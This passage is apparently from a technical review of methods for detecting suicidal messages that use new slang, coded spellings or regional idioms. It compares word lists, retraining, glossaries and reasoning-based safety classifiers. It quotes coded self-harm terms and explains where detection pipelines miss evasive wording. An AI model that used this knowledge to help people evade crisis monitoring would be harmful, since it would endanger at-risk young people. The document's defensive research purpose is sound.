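Counting words that were absent from the training data can reveal new ones, but most of the results are useless. *From 124 Million Tokens to 1,021 Neologisms* (2026) reports that the great majority of words in social media text that standard dictionaries lack are typos, run-together words, bits of code or foreign words. The researchers' software reduced the 124 million tokens to 1,021 candidates, every one of which they still had to check by hand.

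Software that cleans up text can also remove coded spellings. Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, had a language model correct the spelling in teenagers' phone entries before testing a word list on them. This helps match known words, but it could turn an unfamiliar coded spelling into an ordinary word. The team repeated its main analyses without the correction. An operator looking for new wording should likewise search the original text.

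Counting words doesn't reveal when an old word has gained a new meaning, and Wang and colleagues point out that slang often reuses existing words. A helpline could find some of these new meanings by rereading the opening messages of people whom the classifier scored as low risk but a counsellor later judged to be at risk.

### Key phrases from Kids Help Phone conversations

Another approach is to look for new themes instead of new words. Badawi and colleagues used Llama 3, a language model that can run on the helpline's own computers, to summarise the main issues in each finished conversation in up to five short phrases. Three trained crisis responders all reviewed the same 129 conversations and judged 81% of the phrases accurate. The sample favoured difficult conversations, so the share might be higher in ordinary ones. Agreement was 94% for conversations about suicide and 53% for pranks.

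Some phrases described problems the helpline had no label for, even after the team expanded its list from 19 labels to 39. These problems included caregiver burden, forced marriage and trouble with immigration. A helpline could count such phrases each month and, when one becomes more common, read the conversations it came from.

The team tried a search of this kind for two known topics. For bullying, 14 of the 20 conversations found through key phrases were relevant, compared with 5 of 20 for an analyst using keywords. The team also reports a recall of 100% for both methods, but accuracy equals precision in all of these results, which suggests that the team counted only conversations a search had returned. If so, the recall figure doesn't measure what either search missed.

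Badawi and colleagues did not test whether the key phrases could detect new slang, and they leave open whether the method will stay reliable as young people's language changes. If Llama 3 can't interpret an expression, its key phrases may misrepresent the conversation or omit that part. If it can, it may put the expression into plain words, and staff would have to go back to the conversation to see what the young person wrote. The phrases also did worse than FAIIR at identifying the original 19 issues, with an F1 score of at most 0.49 against the 0.71 the paper quotes for FAIIR, so they could add to a classifier but not replace it.

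### Learning the meaning and labelling examples

When staff find a new word, they can ask young people what it means or look for an explanation online. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) covers new Chinese expressions that have a toxic meaning beyond the literal one. In a pilot with 50 sentences, widely used moderation services, including Google's and Baidu's, caught fewer than 20%. The researchers compiled 974 of these expressions by collecting candidates, checking for consensus about their meaning and having people review them. They also found that small language models with a web search tool outperformed much stronger models at detecting new toxic expressions. But a search won't turn up the meaning of a term that nobody has explained publicly, and a small self-harm community may use such terms.

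Experts are a less direct source. For *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, researchers drew phrases from theories of suicide and from questionnaires, then scanned 200 chats from the Israeli helpline Sahar for more. Two experts coded another 50 chats to check the categories, and rated how well the phrases fitted in 50 more. This method should cover the known risk factors well, but it can miss rare expressions. If an expression occurs in one chat in 200, a random sample of 200 chats has a 37% chance of not containing it.

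Labelling takes even longer. Bloom and colleagues' staff read 171,468 entries typed by 22 teenagers, with two people coding each entry, and found 749 related to suicide. If 5% of those had used a new wording, the staff would have found about 37 examples of it.

Operators can save time by searching for a new word and labelling only the results. They need to include harmless uses of the word, or the model may learn to flag it wherever it appears. *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (2025) labels examples of drug slang automatically to train a model that detects whether a word is slang in a particular sentence.

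A classifier can also be updated by training it on new messages that it has labeled itself. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (Agarwal and Nenkova, 2021) found that models consistently improved when they trained on their own labels for newer text. This is risky for new crisis wording, because if the classifier labels a message safe only because it doesn't know the key word, it will then train on that wrong label.

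### Privacy limits on young people's messages

Much of the best training data is confidential. Bloom and colleagues collected entries only from teenagers who consented, and needed a caregiver's permission for those under 18. Software removed passwords, names, places and other identifying details. The team chose not to fine-tune a language model, because sharing the model could have exposed what participants had typed.

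Confidentiality also limits which models researchers can use. Low and colleagues tested commercial language models on public Reddit posts, but for Crisis Text Line conversations they used only smaller models on their own secure computers. Kids Help Phone keeps its research data on its own systems, and Badawi and colleagues chose Llama 3 partly because it could run there.

Removing identifying details can also remove new wording. BuzzFeed News reported on a coded hashtag that is also a common first name, and software that deletes names would probably delete it. Bloom and colleagues made an exception for the names of public figures who had died by suicide, but researchers can't make an exception for a code they don't know.

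Operators may also have to delete old messages they need for retraining. They could ask young people to donate messages or write examples, although those who agree may write differently from those who refuse.

### Extending a word list

A word list is the quickest thing to update. Low and colleagues compared how well two lists recognise the issues in Crisis Text Line conversations. LIWC is a general list that psychologists have used for decades. The Suicide Risk Lexicon covers 49 risk factors, with words and phrases drafted by GPT-4 Turbo and checked by clinicians. For each list, they trained a logistic regression to weight each category of words. The table shows each list's average AUC.

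| Labelled conversations used for training | LIWC | Suicide Risk Lexicon |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 4,000 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The specialised list performed almost as well with 300 conversations as the general one did with 4,000. Gemma 7B, a small language model from 2024, reached 0.82 without any training on these conversations.

The weights belong to categories, so a new word gets a weight as soon as somebody adds it to a category. In the invented classifier from earlier, putting "unalive" in the same category as "kill" would raise the score of "I want to unalive myself tonight" from 0.475 to 0.82. But somebody still has to think of every variant. Low and colleagues note that a list containing "suicide attempt" will miss "attempted suicide".

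Bloom and colleagues built a list for teenagers by combining earlier ones, including those from Low's and Swaminathan's teams, and adding slang and coded words such as "kms" and "unalive". Its recall was 0.86 and its precision 0.57, and it did better overall than the two older lists. Staff read every entry in the test, flagged or not, so the recall calculation includes at-risk messages with no listed word, provided staff understood them. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, had the same recall but a precision of only 0.36.

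Most entries the list flagged were not emergencies. In a larger collection, it flagged 8,247 entries, and staff judged that 53% were related to suicide. Of the related entries, an estimated 20.2% were jokes or exaggeration, and only 14.5% sincerely expressed the writer's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. That 14.5% is roughly one in 13 of all flagged entries. *In their own words* (2026), a study of what teenagers typed before they went to hospital, used the same list because no validated encoder existed for young people's language about suicide.

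Temporarily flagging a word can be worthwhile even if people mostly use it as a joke. In the delay example, the service knows what the new word means after four weeks, so it could flag every message containing the word for the eight weeks until the update is ready. Suppose 10 crisis messages and 100 jokes contain the word each week. The classifier already catches five of the 10 crisis messages, so over eight weeks the rule would find 40 more people and raise up to 800 false alarms. That is up to 20 false alarms for each additional person, which is the limit Swaminathan and colleagues' team set. With 300 jokes a week, there could be 60 false alarms per additional person, and by that standard the service should wait for the retrained model.

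Temporary rules need an end date, and permanent entries need review. *HALTT* (2026) describes a list of hateful words that records how their senses changed over more than a century. A crisis service needs only the last few years of this kind of history, but it should also record when each meaning was current.

### Further pretraining on recent text

Developers can also continue pretraining an encoder on recent messages. This needs no annotators, and in principle the encoder could learn that "unalive" appears in the same contexts as "kill".

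In *An Example of (Too Much) Hyper-Parameter Tuning in Suicide Ideation Detection*, Schoene, Ortega and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on suicide data. They fine-tuned 12 versions of one encoder on 3,977 tweets. The first version was pretrained on tweets up to 2019 and the last on tweets up to September 2022. Experts had sorted the 3,977 tweets into eight categories, such as news, humour and the writer's own suicidality. The team tried 48 combinations of training settings for each version, 576 runs in all.

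Each version's best F1 score was between 0.63 and 0.69, with no clear pattern over time. The oldest version reached 0.68 and the newest 0.65. Only 10% of the runs beat an older type of model's score of 0.62, so the training settings mattered more than the pretraining period.

This is weak evidence that recent pretraining is useless. Schoene and colleagues used a single random split, and their test set had only about 400 tweets, of which around 44 would have expressed the writer's own suicidality, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance. They also don't give the tweets' dates, so readers can't tell which version matched them best.

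Larger studies of other tasks had similar results, though. *Is It Worth the (Environmental) Cost?* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) found that English models adapted to newer social media text did not get better at classifying it. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024) found that models got worse at detecting hate speech in tweets from another period, and pretraining them on text from that period didn't help.

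Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021) offer an explanation in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*. Pretraining on text from the right period made BERT better at predicting hidden words, but the changes it picked up mostly reflected news events and had little to do with the classification task. A crisis encoder might similarly learn the names of new singers and games. Average scores could also hide a benefit for the few messages that use a new word, because none of these studies measured recall on those messages separately.

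### Retraining without losing older knowledge

Röttger and Pierrehumbert found that fine-tuning on labelled comments from the same period as the comments being classified improved classification, and Agarwal and Nenkova found that more recent training data helped in every task they tried.

Training a classifier on new examples can make it worse at recognising older wording, because the training changes the same weights that hold what the model learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three kinds of remedy: replaying some old examples along with the new ones, penalising changes to important weights, and adding new capacity to the model.

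Kang and colleagues measured forgetting with toxic comments they had disguised in nine ways. They trained a BERT classifier on each disguise in turn and tested it after each round.

| Training method | Accuracy after all nine rounds (%) |
|---|---|
| Each new kind alone, in turn | 78.3 |
| All examples together | 85.9 |
| ContiGuard | 86.5 |

Accuracy with the first method fell unevenly, from 84.6% after two rounds to 76.5% after three, 79.7% after seven and 74.3% after eight, so an operator who skipped a test could miss a bad update. Three of the eight existing remedies for forgetting that the team tried ended with lower accuracy than doing nothing, one of them at 63.0%.

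ContiGuard is retrained on a few old examples and has a large language model suggest what each disguised comment means. Its accuracy was 84.7% without the old examples and 82.0% without the suggested meanings, so the meanings apparently helped more.

Forgetting looks far worse in *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems* (2025), in which Senarath and Purohit trained BERT on hate speech against one group after another. On news comments, its final accuracy was 12.9% when they used new data alone, about 65% when they kept 500 old examples for replay, and 76% when they also made altered copies of those examples with related words from Wiktionary. But their model had to name the targeted group as well as recognise hate, so each round added new labels. A crisis classifier keeps the same two labels, so Kang and colleagues' smaller loss is probably a better guide.

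Wiktionary is an appealing source because volunteers add slang quickly, but choosing related words at random worked almost as well as choosing those with a suitable meaning (75.9% compared with 76.2%). Much of the gain may have come from having more varied copies of the old examples.

None of these researchers used crisis messages. For a small encoder, retraining on all the old and new messages together is probably safest, if the operator is allowed to keep the old ones. If not, a few hundred old examples that people have agreed to share would be much better than none.

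### Generating examples of a new word

An operator who knows a new word but has few real messages containing it can ask a language model to write more, both sincere and joking. The generated messages will still lack wording that nobody has noticed, as with the conversations generated for the Quebec hackathon.

Artificial examples can also differ from what people write. Kang and colleagues tested ContiGuard on a separate set of comments that people had disguised themselves, and it did better after training on 20–60% of the artificial data than on all of it. They think this is because their artificial disguises were more extreme than real ones. A service that generates examples should therefore use only a moderate number of them and test the trained classifier on real messages.

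### Resetting the threshold, testing and releasing

Retraining can change a classifier's scores even for messages that have nothing to do with the new word. Suppose 10% of the old training messages were crises and the newly collected examples raise that to 20%. That higher share multiplies the odds the model gives to any message by (0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9) = 2.25, so a harmless message that used to score 0.30 now scores 0.49. With the threshold still at 0.4, the classifier would flag it, and recall would seem to improve even if the model had learned nothing about the new wording. Developers should set the new threshold on messages with a realistic share of crises, then compare the two versions at the same number of false alarms.

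They also need separate results for old and new wording. In the delay example, the update catches four more of the ten people a week who use the new wording. The other 190 use the old wording, and if recall for them fell by two percentage points, the service would miss 3.8 more of them a week, which would cancel nearly the whole gain. Measuring a recall of 0.90 to within two points takes about 860 real crises. A paired test, in which both versions score the same messages, needs fewer.

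Developers should test every update on the same set of old messages, and must keep that set out of the training data. A classifier that does well on it once may do worse after later updates. The misinformation detectors in *Remember Past, Anticipate Future* (2025) usually did best on a news event just after training on it, then got gradually worse as they trained on others.

A silent test before release can reveal an unexpectedly large number of false alarms, but in the delay example each week of testing adds four misses. A service could shorten the test for a small change to a word list and keep the full two weeks for a retrained model. It should also keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.

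Once young people realise that software is scanning their messages, some will change their wording again. Bloom and colleagues therefore expect both word lists and language models to need regular updates. They also warn that some teenagers may disclose less or move to platforms with less monitoring, where an updated classifier would still miss them.

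## Detection by models that reason about meaning

Even a well-run update leaves people undetected for weeks while staff collect and label examples of a new word. Reasoning-based detection can skip that step because a large language model judges each message against a written policy, which still applies when people use different words to mean the same thing.

### How a model applies a written policy

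OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models for classifying content, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, which anyone can download and run. Each model receives the operator's policy and the content to classify, either a single message or a whole chat, then writes out its reasoning and gives a conclusion. A conventional classifier gets only examples that people labelled under the policy, so it has to infer the rule from what the flagged examples have in common.

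Suppose the policy is to flag any message in which the writer expresses a wish to die, and the message is "I want to unalive myself tonight". A model that has never encountered "unalive" can still infer that the message is probably about suicide, because the word contains "alive", "un" usually reverses a word's meaning, and the writer wants to do it to "myself". In the invented logistic classifier, the same word had a weight of 0, so it added nothing to the score.

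A model can also apply a policy without writing out any reasoning. Ponak explains that Mistral's 3-billion-parameter Shieldstral takes the policy as a yes-or-no question and returns the probability of "yes". To change the rule, the operator edits the question. Ponak warns that such models may follow the judgement they acquired in training instead of the policy they are given, and an ordinary safety test won't reveal this if the two agree. An operator can test for this by changing the policy and seeing whether the answers change.

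OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how often each model classified a text correctly under several policies at once. The larger model did so 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, while the general-purpose models they came from scored about 32%. Accuracy on a single policy would be higher. For example, a model with a 93% chance of being right on each of ten policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time. OpenAI gives no separate result for classifying self-harm, and it did not test classification in languages other than English. The larger model got about 83% of general-knowledge questions in French right, but that is weak evidence that it would understand "chu à boutte".

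### Working out a new word from one sentence

The best evidence on how well current models infer the meanings of new words comes from Korean. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) collected 4,271 new words, dated each one, and asked 21 models to define them with and without an example sentence. It separated words that appeared before a model's training data ended from those that appeared afterwards.

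| Correct definitions (%) | Older words, alone | Older words, in a sentence | Newer words, alone | Newer words, in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.9 | 71.9 | 25.8 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.5 | 70.0 | 19.5 | 41.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.8 | 62.2 | 11.2 | 41.8 |
| Average of 13 proprietary models | 34.7 | 51.7 | 11.1 | 31.2 |
| Average of 8 open models | 11.1 | 31.4 | 1.1 | 15.3 |

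Given a single sentence using each newer word, the proprietary models nearly tripled their score but still failed to define more than two-thirds of the words. A crisis detector only has to work out that an unknown word refers to dying, not define it exactly. In an easier task, choosing which of four expressions fitted a gap in a sentence, the proprietary models got 83.3% right for newer words, compared with 25% for guessing. Crisis detection is probably harder than filling the gap but easier than writing the definition.

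Many of the Korean words are built from pieces of familiar ones, which give a model clues to their meaning. Kim and colleagues also left out old words with new meanings, the kind that models defined worst in an earlier English test. *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content* (2025) likewise found that models did notably worse on expressions they had not seen in training, and that larger models in the same family did better.

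### When context is not enough

An arbitrary code word has no parts to interpret, so a model must infer its meaning from the rest of the message. In the COVID-19 experiment by Fillies and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini failed more often than not to restore the original sentence when a single such word was used. Short messages are harder because they provide less context. If someone's opening text to a helpline is five words long and one is a code, even a person who didn't know the code would have to ask what it meant. The policy should therefore let the model answer "unclear", and the service should pass those messages to a person instead of counting them as safe.

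Regional idioms such as "je file pas" cause a different failure because the words look familiar, so the model has no cue to look for another meaning. If it reads the phrase as "I'm not leaving," it can reason correctly from that misreading and conclude that nobody is at risk. Some models that did almost perfectly on expressions from France still missed many from Quebec. More context helps only if the model treats its first reading as doubtful.

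### A current glossary in the prompt

An operator who knows what a new expression means can define it in a glossary in the prompt, next to the policy. The entry for "je file pas" ("I don't feel well") should mention harmless causes such as a cold, because otherwise the model could flag every message that contains the phrase. Software should look up the entries that match a message and insert only those. In the Reddit study by Wang and colleagues, a small model did better with just the relevant definition than when it had to find the terms in the whole glossary.

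*New Terms, New Toxicity* tested an automatic version, in which a small model searches the web for expressions that might be new. The researchers first sorted toxic Chinese expressions by whether the original model, Qwen2.5 7B, could already interpret them.

| Toxic sentences detected (%) | Expressions Qwen2.5 7B knew | Expressions it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned and with web search | 91.7 | 94.1 |
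| Gemini 3 Flash (preview), prompt only | 92.1 | 91.5 |

The published accuracy implies that the improved model wrongly flagged only two of 134 harmless sentences. These results combine the effects of the search and of fine-tuning on 1,595 examples. The test was also favourable, because the researchers accepted an expression as toxic only if its toxic meaning appeared on the first page of search results. A private code would fail that requirement, and a search for it might return an innocent meaning that makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

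### Recall with and without written reasoning

Writing out its reasoning can make a model a worse detector when few false alarms are allowed. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested the same models with and without reasoning on two tasks, detecting unsafe text and detecting answers that their sources did not support. Reasoning usually raised accuracy. But when the researchers set the threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless texts, a fine-tuned Llama model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

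At its default threshold, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of crisis texts but flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. At those rates, in the earlier example of 100 crises among 100,000 messages, it would catch 77 people and raise about 15,300 false alarms. With a limit of about 1,000 false alarms, the service would catch 14 people with reasoning and 40 without.

Reasoning pushed the scores towards 0 or 1, even when they were wrong. In one case the model first gave a harmless text a 9% chance of being unsafe, then raised that to 99% after reasoning. When mistakes score as high as correct answers, no threshold can remove them without also removing correct answers.

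Averaging the scores from both modes worked about as well as the better mode, or better, at least for unsupported answers. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked badly. With the reasoning model QwQ-32B, Chegini and colleagues got 15.5% recall at 1% false alarms using the stated number and 16.8% using the probability the model assigned to the word "unsafe". Without reasoning, recall was 10.0% using the stated number and 30.6% using the probability. An operator should therefore use the word's probability, which it can always get from a model it runs itself.

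None of the texts were crisis messages, and the models were small or medium-sized and dated from 2025 or earlier. Reasoning's disadvantage also shrank as the researchers allowed more false alarms. A helpline that only reorders its queue can tolerate many more false alarms than a platform that alerts parents, so reasoning may suit the helpline better. On one set of medical questions, reasoning raised recall from 26.6% to 70.6% at a 1% false-alarm rate, so an operator has to test models with and without reasoning on its own messages.

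### Implicit wording is not the same as unfamiliar wording

Most tests of suicide detection described as going beyond keywords use implicit messages, which hint at suicidal thoughts in ordinary words. A message can also express those thoughts directly but use a word that the classifier lacks, or hint at them using such a word.

| | Familiar words | Words the classifier may not know |
|---|---|---|
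| Direct | I want to die | I want to unalive myself |
| Implicit | Everyone would be better off without me | Chu tanné de toute ("I'm fed up with everything") |

In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how eight language models reply to messages that imply suicidal thoughts without stating them. They had GPT-4 write over 1,200 messages, each combining an association with life or death, a distorted way of thinking (such as seeing anything short of perfection as total failure) and a source of stress such as money trouble. One message compares life to a film that the writer may not want to see to the end. GPT-4 also judged the replies. An appropriate reply had to clearly encourage the person to seek help, without dismissing their feelings, deepening their hopelessness, offering stock reassurance or encouraging reliance on AI.

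For comparison, the models also replied to 309 Reddit posts that openly mentioned suicidal thoughts. In another round, Li and colleagues told the models that the other person seemed to be going through something difficult.

| Appropriate replies (%) | Implicit | Implicit, with the hint | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.7 | 91.8 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9 | 61.6 | 96.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 43.1 | 44.5 | 77.4 |
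| GPT-4o mini | 31.2 | 56.3 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.6 | 34.3 | 65.7 |

Because the hint helped, Li and colleagues conclude that the models failed mainly because they didn't recognise the danger. That is plausible, but the hint might also make a model suggest professional help to anyone, and the test had no harmless messages to check this. The percentages also don't measure recall, because a model could recognise the risk and still fail by writing a sympathetic reply that never mentions seeking help.

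The third and fifth rows are the test's closest comparison between a model that reasons and one that doesn't, since the distilled model is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason. The distilled model gave nearly four times as many appropriate replies to implicit messages as Llama 3.1. However, DeepSeek's training may have changed more than the reasoning, and the hint reduced the gap from 32 points to 10.

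*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* used an expanded set of 1,605 of these implicit cases and had models classify them instead of replying to them. It also used Reddit posts, half from a forum about suicide and half from a forum for teenagers. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on posts from both forums and prompted GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini with instructions that differed in how readily the models should flag a post. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published recall and F1 scores.

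| (%) | Recall, Reddit | False alarms, Reddit | Recall, implicit cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.7 | 1.9 | 88.5 |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | 84.8 | 13.9 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5, very sensitive prompt | 99.98 | 82 | 99.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, balanced prompt | 90.5 | 6.4 | 94.0 |
| Two stages, language models vote | 98.7 | 3.6 | 99.9 |
| Two stages, feature-based models vote | 98.1 | 2.1 | 99.4 |

GPT-5 missed almost half of the implicit cases with one prompt and 1% with another, so the wording of the policy can matter as much as the model's ability to pick up hints. The sensitive prompt also flagged about four in five posts from the teenagers' forum. The implicit set contained no harmless messages, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100% on it. The near-perfect results in the last column are therefore weak evidence that the model would suit a service that has to limit false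 alarms.

BERT had an advantage on Reddit because it was trained on the same two forums and the labels only recorded which forum a post came from. If GPT-5 flagged a distressed teenager who had posted in the general forum, that would count as an error.

In the last row's method, a language model fills in a short form for each message, recording whether the writer expresses intent, has a plan, says goodbye or is speaking metaphorically, and how distressed they seem. Simpler models then combine these answers with BERT's score. This method produced fewer false alarms than having language models vote, and staff can check each answer against the message.

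Encoders can detect some implicit risk too. In *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals*, Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) used an encoder to predict which Reddit users would later post in the suicide forum. Adding posts by people close to those users in the network improved detection by 10% on average. The comparison group had never used a mental health forum, which made the task easier. Few crisis services could justify collecting those other people's posts.

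### MindGuard, a small specialised rival

A company with enough suitable training data may not need a large reasoning model. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers with 4 and 8 billion parameters for the digital health company Sword Health. For the training data, one language model played patients and another played a therapist, and a judge model labelled 5,812 of the patients' messages as safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk to others. For the test, ten psychologists played patients in chats with a therapy model, and three other psychologists labelled 1,134 of the patient messages.

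The team compared models by how many harmless messages they flagged when the threshold was low enough to catch 90% or 95% of the risky ones:

| False alarms (%) | At 90% recall | At 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| MindGuard 4B | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 8.4 | 13.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 82.2 | 93.1 |

At 90% recall, MindGuard 8B raised about 34 false alarms and the much larger gpt-oss-safeguard about 92. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard's result seems to come from extreme scores. Only about 42 messages were risky, so a model could miss no more than four of them at 90% recall. If it gave five risky messages very low scores, the threshold would have to drop far enough to catch one of them, and most harmless messages might then be flagged too. The same model could do much better at its default threshold.

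The exact percentages are uncertain because the test included so few risky messages, about half of which concerned harm to others. MindGuard also had the advantage of training on the team's own definitions of risk, which the other models received only in a prompt. No part of the test was designed to measure performance on new slang, algospeak or dialect. MindGuard learned from generated conversations, so it probably has the same gaps in vocabulary as the detectors from the Quebec hackathon.

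### Passing uncertain messages to a second model

Running a large reasoning model on every message is expensive, so many systems use a fast classifier first. For self-harm, OpenAI uses small, high-recall classifiers to select relevant content, which an internal reasoning model then reviews. ROOST describes pairing reasoning models with faster, cheaper ones. Liminal's detector sent only conversations near the threshold to its second model.

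This works well if the first classifier is uncertain about the messages it gets wrong. With new wording, it may be confidently wrong instead. Consider 100 crisis messages in wording that the first classifier never learned:

| First classifier's result | Messages | What happens next | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | Staff get an alert | 50 |
| Uncertain | 20 | The reasoning model catches 90% | 18 |
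| Confidently low | 30 | Nothing | 0 |

The system catches 68 of the 100. Even a perfect second model would raise the total only to 70, because the other 30 messages never reach it. If the reasoning model received all 50 unflagged messages and caught 90% of them, the total would be 95. These numbers are invented, but the same problem appears in the two-stage voting results. BERT classified about two-thirds of the Reddit posts by itself with a recall of 98.6%, missing about 80 posts from the suicide forum. The version with language models voting missed about 150 in total, so roughly half of the posts it missed never reached those models.

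The researchers could not have seen this weakness in the implicit cases, because they sent all 1,605 to the second stage. BERT alone would have missed 185 of them. Many of those would probably have reached the second stage anyway, since the system forwards long posts whatever their score, but a text message would be too short to be forwarded for its length.

As with forwarding by length, the system could handle new wording better by sending the reasoning model any message that contains a word that is rare in the training data or listed in the current glossary, even if the message scores close to zero. In the example, if 20 of the 30 low-scoring messages contained such a word, the reasoning model would catch 18 more people, bringing the total to 86. This rule would still miss an old word with a new, undocumented meaning. To find such uses, the operator could send a small random sample of low-scoring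 messages to the reasoning model and have staff review what it flags. The sample would catch few people directly, but it could reveal an expression that the first classifier keeps missing.

The second model can also wrongly clear people whom the first one found. If it also reviews the 50 flagged messages and wrongly clears 10% of them, the total drops from 68 to 63. When wording is changing quickly, letting the second model add flags but not remove them is safer, provided staff can handle the extra false alarms.

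### Reasoning or updating

A fair comparison would set both systems to raise the same number of false alarms and then measure recall separately for familiar and new wording. Nobody appears to have published one for crisis messages. On familiar wording, the evidence favours trained classifiers. MindGuard and BERT both did better than larger general models, and OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4, without task-specific training, detected slang about as well as fine-tuned encoders.

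Suppose a classifier detects 92% of crisis messages in familiar wording and 50% of those in new wording, while a reasoning model with the same false-alarm rate detects 85% and 75%. If 5% of crisis messages use new wording, the classifier detects 90% of all crisis messages and the reasoning model detects 85%. The reasoning model detects more overall only when new wording exceeds 22% of crisis messages. Replacing the classifier would make sense for users whose language changes very quickly, but most services would do better to keep it and add the reasoning model for messages in new wording.

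The reasoning model's clearest advantage is that it can handle a new word sooner. In the earlier example of a 12-week update, labelling and retraining took six weeks. A glossary entry would avoid both, leaving three weeks to notice the word, one to learn its meaning and two for testing. If the entry raised recall as much as retraining would, additional misses would fall from 48 to 24. The three-week delay before anyone notices the word would remain, except where the model can infer the meaning by itself.

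Each message takes longer to check, however, because the model has to write its reasoning before it answers. A few seconds hardly matter in a queue where people wait for minutes, but they are a problem if a chatbot can't reply until the check is finished. OpenAI sometimes runs its reasoning model in the background and intervenes afterwards.

Ponak attributes the cost of each decision mainly to the size of the model and the amount of text it generates. A classifier that gives one-word answers to 100,000 messages generates about 100,000 tokens, while a model that writes 300 tokens of reasoning for each message generates 30 million. At OpenAI, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some product launches. Using two stages may save little computation. The voting system sent 32% of Reddit posts to its second stage but ran three prompts on each, so it made almost as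 many language model calls as running one prompt on every post. Mila's small guardrail runs on an ordinary processor.

Confidentiality requirements may prevent a helpline from using the best reasoning models. A helpline can run gpt-oss-safeguard on its own hardware, but the smaller version did very badly in the MindGuard test, and the larger one needs expensive equipment. The open models that Kim and colleagues tested, which had at most 33 billion parameters, inferred the meanings of new words about half as often as the proprietary ones. Web search creates another privacy risk, since even a single unusual phrase could reveal something about the person who wrote it. A glossary stored on the helpline's own system avoids this risk. Updating a classifier also raises privacy concerns, because the operator has to keep and label people's messages.

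Written reasons make some mistakes easier to diagnose. If the model explains that a teenager "is not leaving", a reviewer from Quebec can see that it misread "je file pas", whereas an encoder's score of 0.08 does not show why the encoder was wrong. But OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the operator's policy. A persuasive explanation could also lead a reviewer to accept a wrong answer. Reviewers should therefore judge at least some messages before they read the model's reasons.

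### The reasoning model's knowledge ages too

A reasoning model's policy may stay valid for years, but the model learns no new words after its training ends. In the Korean test, five models that Kim and colleagues examined over time could define only 13–30% of the new words that appeared in the last year of their training data. There were probably too few written examples of those words yet, so a model's knowledge of slang is already somewhat out of date when it is released.

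Switching to a newer model does not reliably fix this. EXAONE 4.0, a Korean model with 32 billion parameters, defined 1.2% of the older words without context, while its much smaller predecessor, EXAONE 3.0, defined 22.5%. When the words appeared in a sentence, the newer model defined 29.2%, compared with 35.5% for its predecessor. With the same balanced prompt in the two-stage study, GPT-5 found 51.7% of the implicit cases, compared with 94.0% for the older GPT-4o mini. An operator that replaces its reasoning model has to test the new one as carefully as it would test a retrained classifier, on both old and new wording. If a commercial provider changes the model behind its service, the operator may have to run that test on the provider's schedule.
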